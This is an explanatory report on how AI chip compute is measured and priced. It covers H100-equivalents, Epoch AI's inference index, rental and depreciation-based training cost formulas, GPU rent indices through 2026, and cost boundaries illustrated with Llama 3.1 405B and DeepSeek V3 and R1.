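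MLPerf compares different chips on the same training job. In its November 2026 round, Nvidia's new Vera Rubin NVL72 was up to twice as fast per GPU as the GB300 version, according to ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*, which relays Nvidia's account. That was the best result among several tests, so a typical training job would gain less. For serving AI agents, Nvidia claims that the new system produces more than ten times the output per watt of the GB300 version, although MLCommons, the association behind MLPerf, had not yet confirmed that result. A single conversion factor between the two chips cannot be right for both training and serving agents.

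The gap between nominal and measured ratios is much wider for writing text than for training on it:

| Comparison | Ratio of 8-bit peaks | Measured ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 to B200, 60 tokens per second per user | 1.1 | almost 3 | Patel and colleagues |
| GB200 to B200, 130 tokens per second per user | 1.1 | about 1 | Patel and colleagues |
| GB200 to H100, 75 tokens per second per user | 2.5 | up to 55 | Patel and colleagues |
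| GB300 to H100, both using 8-bit numbers | 2.5 | up to 65 | Patel and colleagues |
| GB300 with 4-bit numbers to H100 with 8-bit | 2.5 | up to 100 | Patel and colleagues |

The ratios of 55 to 100 depend on how fast each user wants the text, and "up to" again refers to the newer chip's best case, so they are not general conversion factors. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports another benchmark, which counts how many active agents a system can support. On it, the GB300 had a 20-fold lead over Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200. All the tests indicate that 2.5 is too low for this kind of work, but their ratios differ by a factor of several.

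### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI published a second unit, the Inference Performance Index (IPI), for inference (running a model rather than training it). The IPI estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at the same time. It takes into account memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*).

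An agent works in many steps, such as reading a file, running a program and looking at the result, and its conversation history grows with each one. In the index's standard workload, each request has 262,000 tokens of history already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). This seems reasonably close to current use. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) say in *AgentX InferenceXv3* that long agent sessions now dominate the work of AI companies' servers, and in their recorded coding sessions the cache covered more than 95% of the input.

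By this index, one GB300 is equivalent to eight H200s. Its 8-bit performance doesn't explain that ratio, and it has only twice the H200's memory. Its 4-bit mode and the 72-chip system must account for much of the difference.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to all AI chips sold so far. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, their capacity for agent work grew 4.6 times (90% interval: 4.2 to 5.1), while their combined 8-bit peak grew 2.6 times. Most of the gap comes from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300. By mid-2026, Blackwell made up 50% of the world's peak computing capacity but about 73% of its capacity for agent work. Blackwell chips therefore had 2.7 times as much capacity for agent work per H100-equivalent as all other chips.

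The interval of 4.2 to 5.1 covers uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies have sold, but not possible errors in the index's estimates of chip performance. The index models what the hardware could do and ignores how good the software is. When Epoch AI checked it with Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, GB300s reached only about half the predicted speed.

If every chip reaches only half its predicted speed, the growth rate is still 4.6. But older chips may come closer to their limits. Patel and colleagues found that H200s had been running near their theoretical best on one test for months, leaving no room for software improvements. If Blackwell chips reach half their predicted speed and all the others reach their full predicted speed, the 2026 total is 37% lower, and growth over the year could be as low as 2.9 times, not far above the growth in peak computing. The actual figure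 would be somewhat higher, because the 2025 total also included some Blackwell chips and so would be lower too. Capacity for agents therefore probably grew faster than peak computing, but "nearly twice as much" depends on the new chips' software improving.

Epoch AI expects agent capacity to grow more slowly. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock, so the stock's growth rate has to fall unless sales speed up. The next generation also brings a smaller gain in Epoch AI's model, where agent capacity per GPU rises about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to Vera Rubin, compared with eightfold from the H200 to the GB300.

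### Training that consists largely of writing

A chip's performance at generating text matters for training as well as for serving customers, because generating text can take most of the chip-hours in reinforcement learning. The latest MLPerf Training round includes a reinforcement learning test.

When a run mixes the two kinds of work, the gain from a new chip is:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time writing ÷ speed-up in writing + share of time learning ÷ speed-up in learning)

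The hypothetical run from the last section spends 70% of its chip-hours writing and 30% learning. If it uses H200s, switching to GB300s should make the learning about 2.5 times as fast, judging by peak speed. If GB300s are eight times as fast at writing, as the index predicts, the whole run goes 1 ÷ (0.7 ÷ 8 + 0.3 ÷ 2.53), or 4.9, times as fast. If they are only four times as fast at writing, as they would be if the Kimi K3 check applied to them but not to H200s, the run goes 3.4 times as fast. Converting to H100-equivalents would give 2.5 times in both cases.

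In this example, a developer that moved from 100,000 H100-equivalents of old chips to 100,000 H100-equivalents of new ones could do 1.3 to 1.9 times as much reinforcement learning per month. An outsider who knew only the two totals would miss this gain. A given run would take the same number of operations but waste less chip time.

The index fits reinforcement learning on long programming tasks better than on short mathematics problems. The programming tasks produce a large cache, much like that of the agents in Epoch AI's workload, but the cache for short mathematics problems is very small, so the GB300's advantage there could be quite different.

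### Whether to keep the simple unit

The best argument for H100-equivalents is that anyone can calculate them from a chip's specification sheet, and there is often little other data. Epoch AI's chip database, *Machine learning hardware*, takes its figures mainly from datasheets, and many of its fields are empty because the information is missing or does not apply. Epoch AI could still use H100-equivalents to add chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei into one world total, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported.

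Benchmarks cannot yet express different chips in one unit. AgentX, which SemiAnalysis runs on real hardware, replays the pattern of recorded coding sessions, including their pauses and the extra agents they start. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* lists chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, but not Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's Ascend. The results also change with each software release. This helps people buying chips now, but it makes the results harder to use in a graph from 2022 to 2026 than peak speed, which stays the same for a given chip.

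Critics reply that a stable number can still be irrelevant. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that the same chips can have very different capabilities in different arrangements. In one arrangement, one group of chips reads prompts and another writes answers, because reading needs arithmetic and writing needs memory bandwidth. Both groups then do more useful work, although no chip's peak speed changes. Patel and colleagues found that splitting the work this way produced more text per GPU at almost all speeds they tested. An index based on the chips alone would also miss some of this gain.

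The simple unit is good enough for ordinary training on existing text, provided the estimator also allows for utilisation. It is a poor measure of how much text a fleet can generate. The IPI is better for that purpose even if it is wrong by a factor of two, because peak speed can be wrong by more. Readers also can't recover the chip types from a total in the simple unit, since 253,000 H100-equivalents might be 253,000 H100s or 100,000 GB200s. If a developer or analyst publishes the number of chips of each type, readers can calculate either measure, or a better one when somebody finds it.

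## Pricing a training run: rent, depreciation and purchase

An estimator who knows the type of chip and the number of chip-hours can price a training run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives three ways to do this and applies them to about 40 of the largest models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023.

### The three formulas

The simplest formula treats the developer as a customer who hired every chip:

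rental cost = price per chip-hour × chip-hours

Choosing a rental price is difficult because cloud companies post one price for renting by the hour and lower ones for customers who commit to a year or more. Cottier and colleagues asked for quotes and found that prices were negotiable and could be far below the posted ones. They therefore use the posted price for a three-year commitment, even for developers that may have committed to a shorter term. They use the price from around two months before training began, when the developer probably obtained the chips.

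For a developer that owns its chips, the amortised cost has two parts, hardware and energy:

hardware cost = value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322

energy cost = electricity price × rated power × share of rated power drawn × PUE × chip-hours

Dividing by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, converts chip-hours into chip-years. The 0.322 is the yearly rate at which a chip loses value. It comes from the price-performance of AI chips, which improved by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. New chips therefore do 10^0.14 = 1.38 times as much per dollar as chips from a year earlier, so a year-old chip is worth 1 ÷ 1.38, or 72%, of its original price. The exact loss over the first year is 28%, but the formula uses 0.14 × ln 10 = 0.322 so that the estimator can work from chip-hours alone, without knowing how long the run took. For a three-month run, this shortcut overstates the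 loss by about 4%.

The chip's value when training starts is its purchase price divided by 1.38 for each year since that type of chip became available. In the energy formula, the rated power covers a chip's share of the whole server. GPU servers draw about 75% of their rated power on average. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Cottier and colleagues use a PUE of 1.1 for the largest cloud companies and 1.25 for others.

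The third formula gives the acquisition cost:

acquisition cost = number of chips × price of one chip × 1.64 × 1.23

The server factor of 1.64 covers the processors, memory and links that surround the chips in a server, as well as the manufacturer's markup. It is an average for three older Nvidia chips, whose eight-chip servers cost 1.54 to 1.69 times as much as eight separate chips. One cost breakdown for the H100 implies a factor of only about 1.4. The network factor of 1.23 covers the equipment that connects the servers. This equipment makes up 19% of the total cost in Nvidia's reference design for H100 clusters, so the total is 1 ÷ 0.81, or 1.23, times the price of the servers. Together, the two factors roughly double the price of the bare chip. The starting value in the amortised formula also includes both factors.

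The rental cost is what a developer would pay to rent the hardware for the training run. The amortised cost is the right one to compare with a model's earnings, because the cluster is also used for other work and this figure includes only the run's share of its cost. The acquisition cost is the capital a newcomer needs to buy the cluster before it can start training.

The amortised formula leaves out the cost of the building, its staff and the interest on any loan. A rental price has to cover all of these and the cloud company's profit, so it should be higher than the amortised cost. For the models in the study, it was about twice as high on average.

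### GPT-4

Cottier and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had an amortised training cost of $40 million, including energy, the highest of any publicly announced model in their data. The hardware used to train it cost $800 million to acquire, 20 times as much. Neither figure includes the cost of experiments or staff.

For models trained on GPUs, the 90% interval for the amortised cost runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, which is $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. The interval for the acquisition cost runs from half to double the estimate, or $400 million to $1.6 billion for GPT-4. The acquisition cost is more certain because it does not depend on how long the run took. An estimate of chip-hours alone can be off by a factor of three when the developer has not published the figure.

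The researchers could check their method on only two models whose developers had reported both compute and cost. Meta's training log for OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, gives 793.5 hours at $2,500 per cluster-hour, or $1.98 million. The rental formula gave $1.5 million and the amortised formula $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open-weight model from a research collaboration, the final run's share of the project's budget was about $1.2 million, between the amortised estimate of $0.8 million and the rental estimate of $2 million. Two small models cannot validate a method for runs that cost tens of times more, but the reported costs are at least roughly the size the formulas predict. The OPT figure also suggests that a price quoted per cluster-hour is closer to a rental cost than to an owner's cost.

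### Llama 3.1 405B priced three ways

Llama 3.1 405B is easier to price than GPT-4 because Meta published how much compute time it used, 30.84 million H100-hours. The price of the chips is still an assumption. You et al. put the price of an H100 at more than $20,000. Multiplying $20,000 by a server factor of 1.64 and then by 1.23 gives about $40,000 per installed chip. A server factor of 1.4 would give about $34,000.

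| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware cost | $40,000 × (30.84 million ÷ 8,760) × 0.322 | $45 million |
| Energy | $0.0834 per kWh × 1.275 kW × 0.75 × 1.1 × 30.84 million | $2.7 million |
| Rental cost | $2.50 × 30.84 million | $77 million |
| Acquisition cost | $40,000 × 16,384 | $655 million |

The electricity price is Epoch AI's average for places where American companies build data centres, and the 1.275 kilowatts is its figure for an H100's share of a server's power draw. Electricity comes to about 9 cents per chip-hour, so even doubling its price would add less than 4% to the rental cost.

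The $45 million estimate is based on the chips being new when training began. The H100 had been available for over a year by early 2024, so under Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rule its value would have fallen to about 68% of the purchase price. This would reduce the hardware cost to about $31 million.

The acquisition cost depends on how quickly the developer wants to finish the run. With half as many chips, the run would take 157 days instead of 78, and the cluster would cost $328 million instead of $655 million. Rent and depreciation would stay about the same. A very large acquisition cost can therefore mean a big model, a short deadline or both.

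### Rental prices since 2023

The $2.50 in the table was a typical price for a one-year contract in the first half of 2024. Prices were higher or lower in other years. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a range of H100 prices for each period, excluding the cheapest 25% and most expensive 25% of the market. The last column below multiplies the middle of that range by Llama's chip-hours.

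| Date | One-year H100 contract, per chip-hour | Llama's rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $94 million |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $72 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $62 million |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $52 million |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $55 million |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $72 million |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $74 million |

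The fall until late 2025 was expected of an ageing chip, but the rise afterwards surprised most of the market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise mainly to demand for AI agents and for generated images and video. Supply also tightened as memory prices jumped in January 2026, server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost, and some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new clusters. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the year's rise in GPU-hour prices at about 30% by May.

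Prices seem to have kept rising, though the later figures come from other firms and do not continue the same series. The H100 went from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in August, according to Silicon Data figures cited by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). Two articles report the October figures that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) took from the data company Ornn, but they disagree on how much H100 rents had risen since January. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35%, while a second iXBT article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 54%. The iXBT article lists increases since January ranging from 9% for the A100 to 143% for the H200. Asianet Newsable gives the same two percentages as the amounts by which rents exceeded the level implied by a steady six-year decline. One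 of the articles has probably mixed up the comparisons, so 35% is the safer figure for the H100.

Rental price indices can differ even on whether prices rose or fell. By Ornn's data, H100 rents fell as much as 23% below their January level in the first quarter of 2026. In SemiAnalysis' survey, prices for one-year contracts rose by about a third between January and March. SemiAnalysis' own composite index, which mixes contract surveys with prices from cloud companies and marketplaces, fell only from $2.82 to $2.80.

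SemiAnalysis's explanation is that companies that rent out chips by the hour usually keep their prices fixed for long periods, so when demand rises, the chips sell out before the price changes. Hourly H100s were sold out in February and March 2026, so hardly anybody could rent one at the posted price. Contracts of six months or more make up most of the market, but buyers and sellers negotiate these privately. People who needed chips immediately paid far more. Some bid $14 an hour for Nvidia's B200 on Amazon's spot market, while the composite index for the chip was $3.68 in April.

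An estimator can now choose among several published indices:

- SemiAnalysis updates its composite index hourly and distributes the H100 version on Bloomberg terminals. Its separate index of one-year contracts draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers.
- Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks posted prices for 17 chips at 75 providers. The group that includes the H100 rose only from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. But it also contains cheaper chips such as the A100, and the listings behind the median change from month to month.
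- Shanghai Metals Market, which reports commodity prices, publishes indices for China. In *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000*, it reports an October 2026 quote of about 14.6 yuan per GPU-hour for a five-year contract.

Some of these firms have a stake in the market they measure. SemiAnalysis arranges rentals between AI companies and cloud providers. Ornn is building a market in futures contracts on computing. a16z, which publicised Ornn's data, has invested in Ornn through its crypto fund, according to a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn*. These interests are a reason to compare more than one index, though they don't make the firms' numbers wrong.

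The relevant price for a past training run is the one in the contract, which the developer may have signed years earlier. The price on the day of the estimate gives the cost of repeating the run now. AI companies often commit to large clusters for four or five years, so a company that signed at $3 per GPU-hour in 2023 could still have been paying that rate in October 2025, when a new customer paid $1.70. Large customers also get discounts. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour in 2024, with a range of $1.50 to $2.50.

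### How long chips keep their value

Companies' accounts use a simpler method of depreciation than Cottier and colleagues do. A company chooses a useful life for its servers and writes off an equal part of the purchase price each year. Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours are about 3,520 chip-years, so at $40,000 per chip:

amortised cost = $141 million ÷ useful life in years

Depreciating the chips over six years puts the cost of the training run at about $23 million, and over three years at about $47 million. Meta's own figure of 5.5 years gives $26 million. Meta paid the same price for the chips in each case, and the assumed life only determines how much of that price is assigned to this run and how much to the chips' later use.

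For companies that buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment, the choice of useful life changes reported profits by billions. Mint's *The accounting uproar over how fast an AI chip depreciates* traces the changes at four companies. Alphabet and Microsoft extended their equipment's useful life from three years in 2020 to six. Amazon went from four years to six by 2024, then shortened the life of some servers and networking equipment to five in 2025. Meta, which had used as little as three years in 2020, moved most of its equipment to 5.5 years in 2025.

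Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 US housing collapse, called such extensions "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He thinks the hardware has an economic life of two to three years. He estimates that using that lifespan would reduce the big cloud companies' reported earnings by a total of more than $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to the National Law Review. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) puts the life at one or two years, because Nvidia now releases new chips every year instead of every 18 to 24 months.

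The critics argue that old chips that still work have to compete with new ones that do more for the same money. Advisor Perspectives (2025) points out that electricity shortages could make this worse. GB200s need less power than H100s for the same peak speed, so a company that cannot get more power can raise its computing capacity by about 75% by replacing working H100s with GB200s.

The companies' defenders argue that an old chip that is already paid for can still make money, however good the newer ones are. An H100 uses about 9 cents' worth of electricity an hour, so its owner profits from leaving it on as long as somebody will rent it for well above that and the site has power to spare. Nvidia says its customers depreciate chips over four to six years based on how long they have seen the hardware last and stay in use. Mint adds that the effect on profits is small relative to the uproar.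 Meta's longer schedule reduced its depreciation by $2.3 billion in the first nine months of 2025, when its pretax profit was over $60 billion.

Rents can be used to check the shorter estimates of a chip's useful life. At $2.50 an hour, a $40,000 chip must be rented out continuously for 16,000 hours, or 22 months, to cover its price, before any running costs. At the October 2025 rent of $1.70, this takes 32 months. If H100s became worthless after one or two years, few buyers could have recovered their money at these rents. Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports an offer of an H100 server in China for 3.4 million yuan. Even the highest monthly rent, 85,000 yuan, would take 40 months to cover that price. This was a single quote, and a buyer at that price must expect the server to have a long useful life or have few alternatives.

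Resale prices give more direct evidence of how fast chips lose value. In late 2025, an H100 system in its third year of use sold for about 45% of the price of a new one, according to Silicon Data figures published in Mint. Halfway through the third year, a six-year straight-line schedule leaves 58% of the price, and a three-year schedule leaves 17%. Cottier and colleagues' rate of decline, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, leaves 45%. The match is closer than their method would lead one to expect, since they took the rate from chips' speed in 32-bit arithmetic, which AI training now uses little. Still, it suggests that the value falls quickly at first and more slowly later. If so, six years may be a reasonable life, but equal yearly amounts assign too little of the cost to the first years. Large training runs tend to use new chips, so six-year straight-line accounts would understate their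 cost.

The rise in rents in 2026 was evidence against the critics. SemiAnalysis reports that customers renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, some until 2028. The Chinese five-year quote was only about 3% below a one-year quote from another region, which would be odd if H100s were about to become worthless, although nobody had signed the contract yet. But a shortage caused the rise, so it may not last. Rents for Sarı's group of the oldest chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour over the same two years, while rents for newer chips rose. The H100 has been on sale only since late 2022, so no large fleet of them has yet reached the age of six.

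The rise also exposes a weakness in amortised cost. If chips hold their value during a run, the formula gives a hardware cost of zero, even though the owner could have rented the chips out for $2.40 an hour. In a shortage, this lost rent is the owner's real cost, so the rental formula is the better guide even for a company that owns all its chips.

In October 2026, Microsoft extended the useful life of its offices and data centres from 15 years to 25, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. The change applies to the buildings, not the chips inside them. Outsiders also have trouble finding depreciation figures, because Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle do not list depreciation separately on their income statements, according to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*. A new American accounting standard will require companies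 to report it separately, but most of them will not have to do so until 2028.

### The cost of a gigawatt

The acquisition formula covers only the servers and their network. Companies that build their own sites also pay for the building, the cooling and the grid connection. Including these, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that a typical American site owned by a large cloud company, with one gigawatt of IT power and only GB200 chips, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. At about 2,090 watts per GPU, such a site holds about 480,000 GPUs, so the up-front cost is about $79,000 per GPU.

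Epoch AI assumes the whole site draws 1.14 times the IT power, so $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power is about $33 billion per gigawatt of site power. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware.

Under Epoch AI's assumptions about prices and use, electricity makes up about $0.6 billion of the yearly operating cost. Nearly all other costs are capital, so the cost per year depends mostly on how long the equipment lasts. Epoch AI converts capital to a yearly cost by multiplying it by a capital recovery factor, the equal yearly payment that repays one dollar over the life of the equipment, with a return for investors. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings. The total is $8.5 billion a year, but it rises to about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasts only three years and falls to about $7 billion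 if it lasts seven.

Dividing $8.5 billion by the number of GPUs and the hours in a year gives about $2.03 per GB200 hour. The figure ranges from $3.10 for three years to $1.67 for seven. It covers more of an owner's costs than the amortised formula does, because it includes the building and the cost of capital. A cloud company renting out chips must also cover idle hours and make a profit. The composite index for the B200, which is nearly as fast as the GB200, was $3.68 an hour in April 2026.

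Newer hardware can also lower the cost of repeating an old training run. By peak speed, a one-gigawatt site of GB200s equals about 1.2 million H100s, so it could do the work of Llama's 30.84 million H100-hours in about 26 hours. At $8.5 billion a year, 26 hours of the site's time costs about $25 million. Spreading one such run over a whole site would reduce efficiency, so the real cost would be higher, but probably still well below the $77 million that the same work cost on rented H100s in 2024.

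### Adjusting for inflation

Cottier and colleagues state their costs in 2023 dollars. Anyone who compares them with a bill from 2026 should first convert one of the two:

cost in 2026 dollars = cost in 2023 dollars × price index for 2026 ÷ price index for 2023

The inflation index should be a general one, such as consumer prices or the GDP deflator (which covers everything an economy produces). If prices rose by 3% a year, GPT-4's $40 million would become about $44 million in 2026 dollars. For a single model, this adjustment is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. It matters more in a graph that covers ten years, because 3% a year compounds to 34%.

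An index of chip rents is unsuitable for this adjustment because it removes the price difference altogether. Llama's rental cost was $94 million at early 2023 prices and $52 million at October 2025 prices, but dividing each figure by the hourly rent per chip at the time gives the same 30.84 million chip-hours.

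## Deciding which compute counts as the cost of a model

Rental prices for an H100 have varied by about a factor of two since 2023. A cost estimate can depend more on which chip-hours it includes, because a developer has usually trained many smaller models, abandoned some ideas and paid people to do the work before releasing a model.

### The possible boundaries

A cost figure can stop at any of these points. Each one includes everything above it.

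1. Final pre-training run: the long pass through trillions of tokens that produced the released model.
2. Post-training: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which turn the pre-trained "base" model into an assistant or a reasoning model.
3. Synthetic data: the computing that other models need to write or score training examples.
4. Failed runs: runs that the developer abandoned, or stretches of training it had to repeat.
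5. Experiments: smaller models and trial runs that test designs, settings and data.
6. Staff: pay and shares for the researchers and engineers.
7. Data: buying, licensing and labelling the training material.

Compute further down the list is harder to assign to one model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried out two main features of DeepSeek-V3 on its predecessor, V2. V2's final training run took about 1.0e24 FLOP, and counting it toward V3 would add about 30% to V3's operations. DeepSeek later built its reasoning model R1 on V3's base model, so adding the full compute for V3 to the full compute for R1 counts the same pre-training run twice.

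A workable rule is to count whatever somebody would have to pay for in the situation the question describes.

| Question | What to count |
|---|---|
| How efficient was the training method? | The final pre-training run, in operations or chip-hours |
| What would it cost to repeat the model from a published recipe? | The final run and post-training, plus any synthetic data that the developer did not release |
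| What would a competitor without the recipe have to spend? | Experiments, failures, staff and data as well, minus whatever it can learn from others |
| Has the model earned back its cost? | All of the above, with a share of any research that served several models |
| How much money does a company need to stay in the race? | The company's whole research spending, plus the hardware if it buys its own |

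### DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million

DeepSeek gave the cost of V3 in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each GPU.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
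| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek says in the same report that the total covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The official training apparently had no failed stretches to add to the total, because DeepSeek says it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model.

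Outsiders can check the reported GPU-hours with the two methods for counting operations. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The counting method gives 6 × 3.7e10 × 1.48e13, or 3.3e24 FLOP. An H800 has the same computing speed as an H100 but slower network links. The chips could have performed 9.5e24 FLOP in 2.664 million hours at their 16-bit peak, so the implied utilisation is about 35%. DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and utilisation is about 17% when measured against the 8-bit peak. Neither utilisation figure is suspicious, and Epoch AI, which did a similar calculation, called the reported numbers "if anything high" for a model of this design.

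The test depends on DeepSeek's own figure for the number of tokens, although anyone can check the number of parameters because DeepSeek released the model. If V3 had trained on twice as much text in the same hours, utilisation would have been about 69%, which is hard to believe. DeepSeek would therefore have had to understate both the amount of text and the hours to hide a much larger run.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives a second check using general formulas for how training compute grows with model size. The formulas predict 2.9e24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3, within about 10% of DeepSeek's hours. The paper's predicted cost is $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, because it assumes a price of about $1.16 per GPU-hour.

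Llama 3.1 405B is a fair comparison for V3 because Meta also published its training hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million H800-hours with Llama's 30.84 million H100-hours and judges V3 to be as good or better. Llama took about 11 times as many hours because its training needed about 11.5 times as many operations. That difference in operations comes almost entirely from model size, since Llama has 405 billion active parameters and V3 has 37 billion. The implied chip utilisation is about 35% for both models, so it doesn't explain the gap in hours.

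The $10,000 for post-training looks small partly because DeepSeek transferred some reasoning ability to V3 from one of its R1-series models. The table does not include the cost of training that model.

### Comparisons with other companies' totals

DeepSeek's low costs became world news in January 2025, after it released R1. TechSpot reports that Nvidia lost a record $600 billion in market value in one day. Many people compared V3's figure with much larger ones for American models without asking whether both covered the same costs. The *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) puts V3's cost at one-fiftieth that of comparable models, which would make those models about $280 million each. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares $5–6 million for V3 with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a ratio of about 18.

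Part of the gap is real. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took between 1e25 and 5e25 FLOP to train. At V3's price and utilisation, that many operations would cost between $16 million and $81 million. GPT-4o's final run would then have cost 3 to 15 times as much as V3's, a large difference but smaller than the ratios being quoted.

Other commentators made the opposite mistake and treated DeepSeek's hardware as the cost of its model. In early 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million for operating them. It believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. TechSpot described the $1.6 billion as the "true costs" behind the $5.576 million. Deccan Herald gave $1.3 billion of server spending as the corrected cost of training.

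These estimates are not very firm. SemiAnalysis presents them as its own analysis and belief, and the summaries disagree. OODAloop also gives $1.3 billion for the servers, plus more than $500 million of spending on GPUs over the company's history. At $1.6 billion for 50,000 chips, each chip would have cost $32,000 with its server, close to the $34,000–40,000 estimated earlier for an installed H100. The total is therefore consistent with the chip count, but the chip count is the least certain part of the estimate. DeepSeek may eventually have to publish accounts that settle the matter. *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models*, a Reuters report from August 2026 carried by The Standard, cites sources who say the company is preparing for a possible stock-market listing.

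Even if SemiAnalysis is right, $1.6 billion is the cost of the hardware DeepSeek had available, not the cost of V3. The $5.576 million figure covers only the final run's use of that hardware. The V3 run used 2,048 chips for less than two months. If an H800 cost as much to install as an H100, about $40,000, buying those chips would have cost about $82 million. The 20,000 H800s and H100s in SemiAnalysis' estimate provide 175 million chip-hours a year, and V3's official training used 1.6% of that. SemiAnalysis also says that DeepSeek shares its chips with High-Flyer, a related trading firm, and that the two use them for trading, serving customers and research.

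### What DeepSeek disclosed for R1

DeepSeek did not publish a cost for R1 until September 2025, when a peer-reviewed version of the *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) paper appeared in *Nature*. The total was 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. It has three parts:

- R1-Zero, a separate model, took 101,000 hours (512 chips for 198 hours).
- Making examples for fine-tuning took 5,000 hours.
- R1 itself took 41,000 hours (512 chips for 80 hours).

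The $294,000 total excludes the base model, V3, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts at about $6 million. Adding V3's pre-training and its training on longer texts brings R1 to 2.93 million GPU-hours, or about $5.9 million. DeepSeek also did not include the hours it spent on preparatory experiments for R1, which used a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips.

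DeepSeek made about 600,000 of the fine-tuning examples by rejection sampling, so a compute estimate based only on the examples it kept would be too low. The reported hours don't have this problem if they include the time taken to generate the rejected answers.

Some news stories again set the $294,000 figure beside numbers that cover different work. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compares it with a projection by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a new model could cost more than $100 billion. This sets the post-training of an existing model against everything that a future model might need. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reports the cost alongside 80 hours on 512 chips, but that chip time accounts for only $82,000. The other $212,000 went to R1-Zero and the fine-tuning data.

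Estimates of V3's cost also vary. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports a range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, depending on the source. At around $2 an hour, the final run can't have cost as much as the higher estimates, so those must include experiments, hardware or staff.

### How much the rest of the project adds

Cottier and colleagues multiply the compute of the final run by a factor to cover experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. They assume that the factor lies between 1.2 and 4 with 90% probability, with a median of 2.2. Their evidence comes from a few projects that ended by 2022:

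- OpenAI's published smaller versions of GPT-3 add 14% to the compute of the largest one. This is a minimum, because it leaves out failures and unpublished experiments.
- Smaller models took about 63% of the compute in the BLOOM project, so the project used about 2.7 times as much as the final run.
- The developers of OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- One estimate for all of Meta's AI infrastructure gives one unit of experiments for every two of training, or a factor of 1.5. Its "training" already includes some retraining and tuning.

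Cottier and colleagues estimate a hardware cost of $90 million for the whole development of GPT-4, compared with $40 million for the final run. They got the larger number by applying their assumed factor, so the pair is not evidence that development costs about twice as much as the final run, although people sometimes quote it as such.

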